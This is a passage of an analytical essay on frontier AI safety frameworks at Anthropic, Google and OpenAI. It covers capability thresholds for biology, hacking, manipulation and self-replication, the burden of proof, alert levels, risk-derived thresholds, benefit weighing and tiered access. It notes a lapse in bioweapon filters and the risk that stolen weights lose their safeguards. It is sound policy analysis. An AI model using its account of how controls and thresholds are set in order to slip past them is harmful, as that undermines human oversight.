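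Google moved in the opposite direction. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for manipulation, based on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation, and in February 2026 it also dropped hacking from its policy. Anthropic had previously listed hacking as a possible danger but said the right threshold was unclear. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company removed the category without settling what the threshold should be.

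According to its changelog, Anthropic also removed a numerical safety margin from its policy in October 2024. The original policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the danger line. The company dropped the number because the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large a buffer should be. In the same revision, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify them.

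The most important change was to what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that promise, Anthropic could go past each threshold only if its safeguards were adequate. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the commitments that remain unconditional, including filters, access controls and security measures at the biology thresholds.

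Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Otherwise, most of its thresholds now trigger duties instead of a halt.

### Decisions made in doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the biology threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Since the 2024 revision, the company's policy had required it to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, and to apply stricter safeguards if it could not.

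OpenAI has similarly treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level of its framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Mythos 5 met its lower biology threshold but not the higher one, and applied safeguards against both kinds of risk anyway. This conclusion therefore made little difference to users at the time, but it meant that Anthropic could later remove the safeguards for the higher threshold without breaking its own rule.

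Safeguards can fail even after a model has clearly crossed a threshold. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

Google tries to act before a model reaches a critical level. For each level, it sets an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan, which usually means safeguards. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but, in Google's judgment, not the critical level.

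This is a margin measured in time, and Google can widen it if progress speeds up. Google can also raise the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is sensible when a test was too easy and set off a false alarm. But outsiders can't tell whether Google raised the threshold to make it more accurate or because the old one was inconvenient, unless it publishes both thresholds and the evidence for the change.

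### Do thresholds based on a finished weapon favour "not crossed"?

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build and use a biological weapon, so evaluators rely on partial evidence, such as knowledge tests, written plans and trials of single steps. If the threshold refers to the whole project, a company needs evidence about every step to conclude that the model has crossed it, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one step where the evidence is missing or weak. This can bias the verdict toward "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

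Suppose a weapon takes eight steps to make, and evaluators are 90% sure, independently for each step, that the model gives enough help. They can then be only 43% sure that it helps enough with all eight. If a threshold counts as crossed only when crossing is more likely than not, they would conclude that the model hasn't crossed it, even though the model probably helps enough with each step taken individually.

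One remedy is to keep the existing thresholds and add lower warning levels based on things evaluators can measure. A company might commit to stronger safeguards once a model halves the time a trained biologist needs for a difficult step, or once its plan needs only a few corrections from an expert. The company would then have to act on partial evidence or explain why it was not adding safeguards.

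Companies have moved in opposite directions on lower risk levels. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk that year to concentrate on its two highest levels. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones to spot less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for AI research. But Google's tracked level for biology is still defined by attacks and their harm, so it has the same problem as the higher level. It requires proof of a smaller disaster, while a warning level would require proof of only a single step toward one.

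There are good objections to warning levels. Making a step easier doesn't always increase the danger. If attackers still cannot get past one step, help with the other seven changes little, and safeguards triggered by those seven would burden researchers while adding almost no protection. Small trials, such as Anthropic's with biologists, are also so noisy that a model could cross a warning level by chance. A precise public list of the hardest steps might also help attackers decide where to focus their efforts.

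The bias also depends on the burden of proof. In the example above, a 43% chance that a model can help build a weapon is far too high to rule out the danger, so the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 would have led to stricter safeguards with the same threshold and evidence. A company that really acts whenever it cannot rule out danger gains less from warning levels. They are most useful for companies that wait for proof, and for outsiders who want to know in advance what a company will do.

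### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold. This opens the judgment about acceptable risk to debate. The risk threshold can also stay fixed while the capability threshold changes with the safeguards, the attackers and how the model is released.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose society accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that AI enables an additional biological attack. Twenty groups a year try to get help from a model, and safeguards stop 95% of them, so on average one group gets help. The model may then raise that group's chance of completing an attack by at most 0.1 percentage points. If anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards, all twenty groups get help, and the same risk threshold allows an increase of only 0.005 percentage points per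 group, a capability threshold twenty times lower.

The calculation also shows why companies avoid this method. In a trial like the laboratory study of novices, where about 6% of participants succeeded, researchers would need nearly a million people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. They would instead have to estimate the effect from a model of the attack, and the evidence in biology is still too limited for that.

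Companies rarely attempt even the first step, which is to state how much risk they would tolerate. The 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for stating risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, as Google's current framework still does.

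Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to immature science. The standard was demanding, however, and some of the reviewers had helped write it. The scores also measure written commitments rather than conduct, and the companies have since revised several of the frameworks.

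### Does any of them weigh the benefit?

The laws set their thresholds by compute, revenue and harm. None of these instruments is designed to find the capability level where benefits most outweigh harms. This follows a tradition in safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general risk-management standards cover opportunities as well as losses, while safety standards cover only harm to people, society and infrastructure. They prefer the safety standards for advanced AI.

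The companies mention benefits but rarely use them to set a line. OpenAI introduces each of its main risk categories with a benefit, such as the "discoveries and cures" that biological capabilities can lead to, but it defines its risk tiers without reference to benefits. Google weighs benefits when it chooses safeguards. It recommends less than the highest security for models with dangerous hacking ability, partly because stricter security would slow innovation. It would also accept weaker security if it judged that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweighed the risks.

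Anthropic goes furthest by requiring every risk report to include a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company's stated aim is that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Taken literally, this sets the limit at the break-even point rather than the peak, so a model at level 6 in the invented example from the beginning would pass.

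Another part of the policy requires Anthropic to discuss the benefits of advancing the technology further if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead by pointing to its competitors. This comes closer to the right question, which is what the next step would add. But the company that profits from the step also weighs its benefits against its harms, and it doesn't have to express the two in comparable units.

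### One model, several lines

Companies increasingly avoid drawing a single line. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the public version's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November, Anthropic was accepting applications for Mythos 5.2 from organisations in both cybersecurity and biomedical research. Its policy contains no threshold for hacking, so it now relies on access controls where it might have used a threshold.

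Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

In the invented example, suppose vetted users account for half of the benefit at every capability level but only 10% of the harm. With a single line at level 4, society gains 144 units. With separate lines, the best level is about 3 for the public and about 8 for vetted users, and the total gain rises to 196 units, even though level 8 is beyond the break-even point for unrestricted use.

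| Vetted users' share of the harm | One line at level 4 | Level 3 for the public, level 8 for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 144 | 196 |
| 20% | 144 | about 148 |
| 50% | 144 | 2 |

The gain from using two lines depends on how well vetting works. If vetted users would cause a little over 20% of the harm at any level, two lines are no better than one. If they would cause half of it, nearly all the benefit disappears. A regulator who replaces one line with several therefore has to measure how well a company can tell good users from bad ones, as well as what its model can do.

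Tiers also depend on keeping the model's weights secure. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so anyone who stole its weights could remove the public version's safeguards. In the example, everyone would then have access to level 8, where the net benefit is −128 units.
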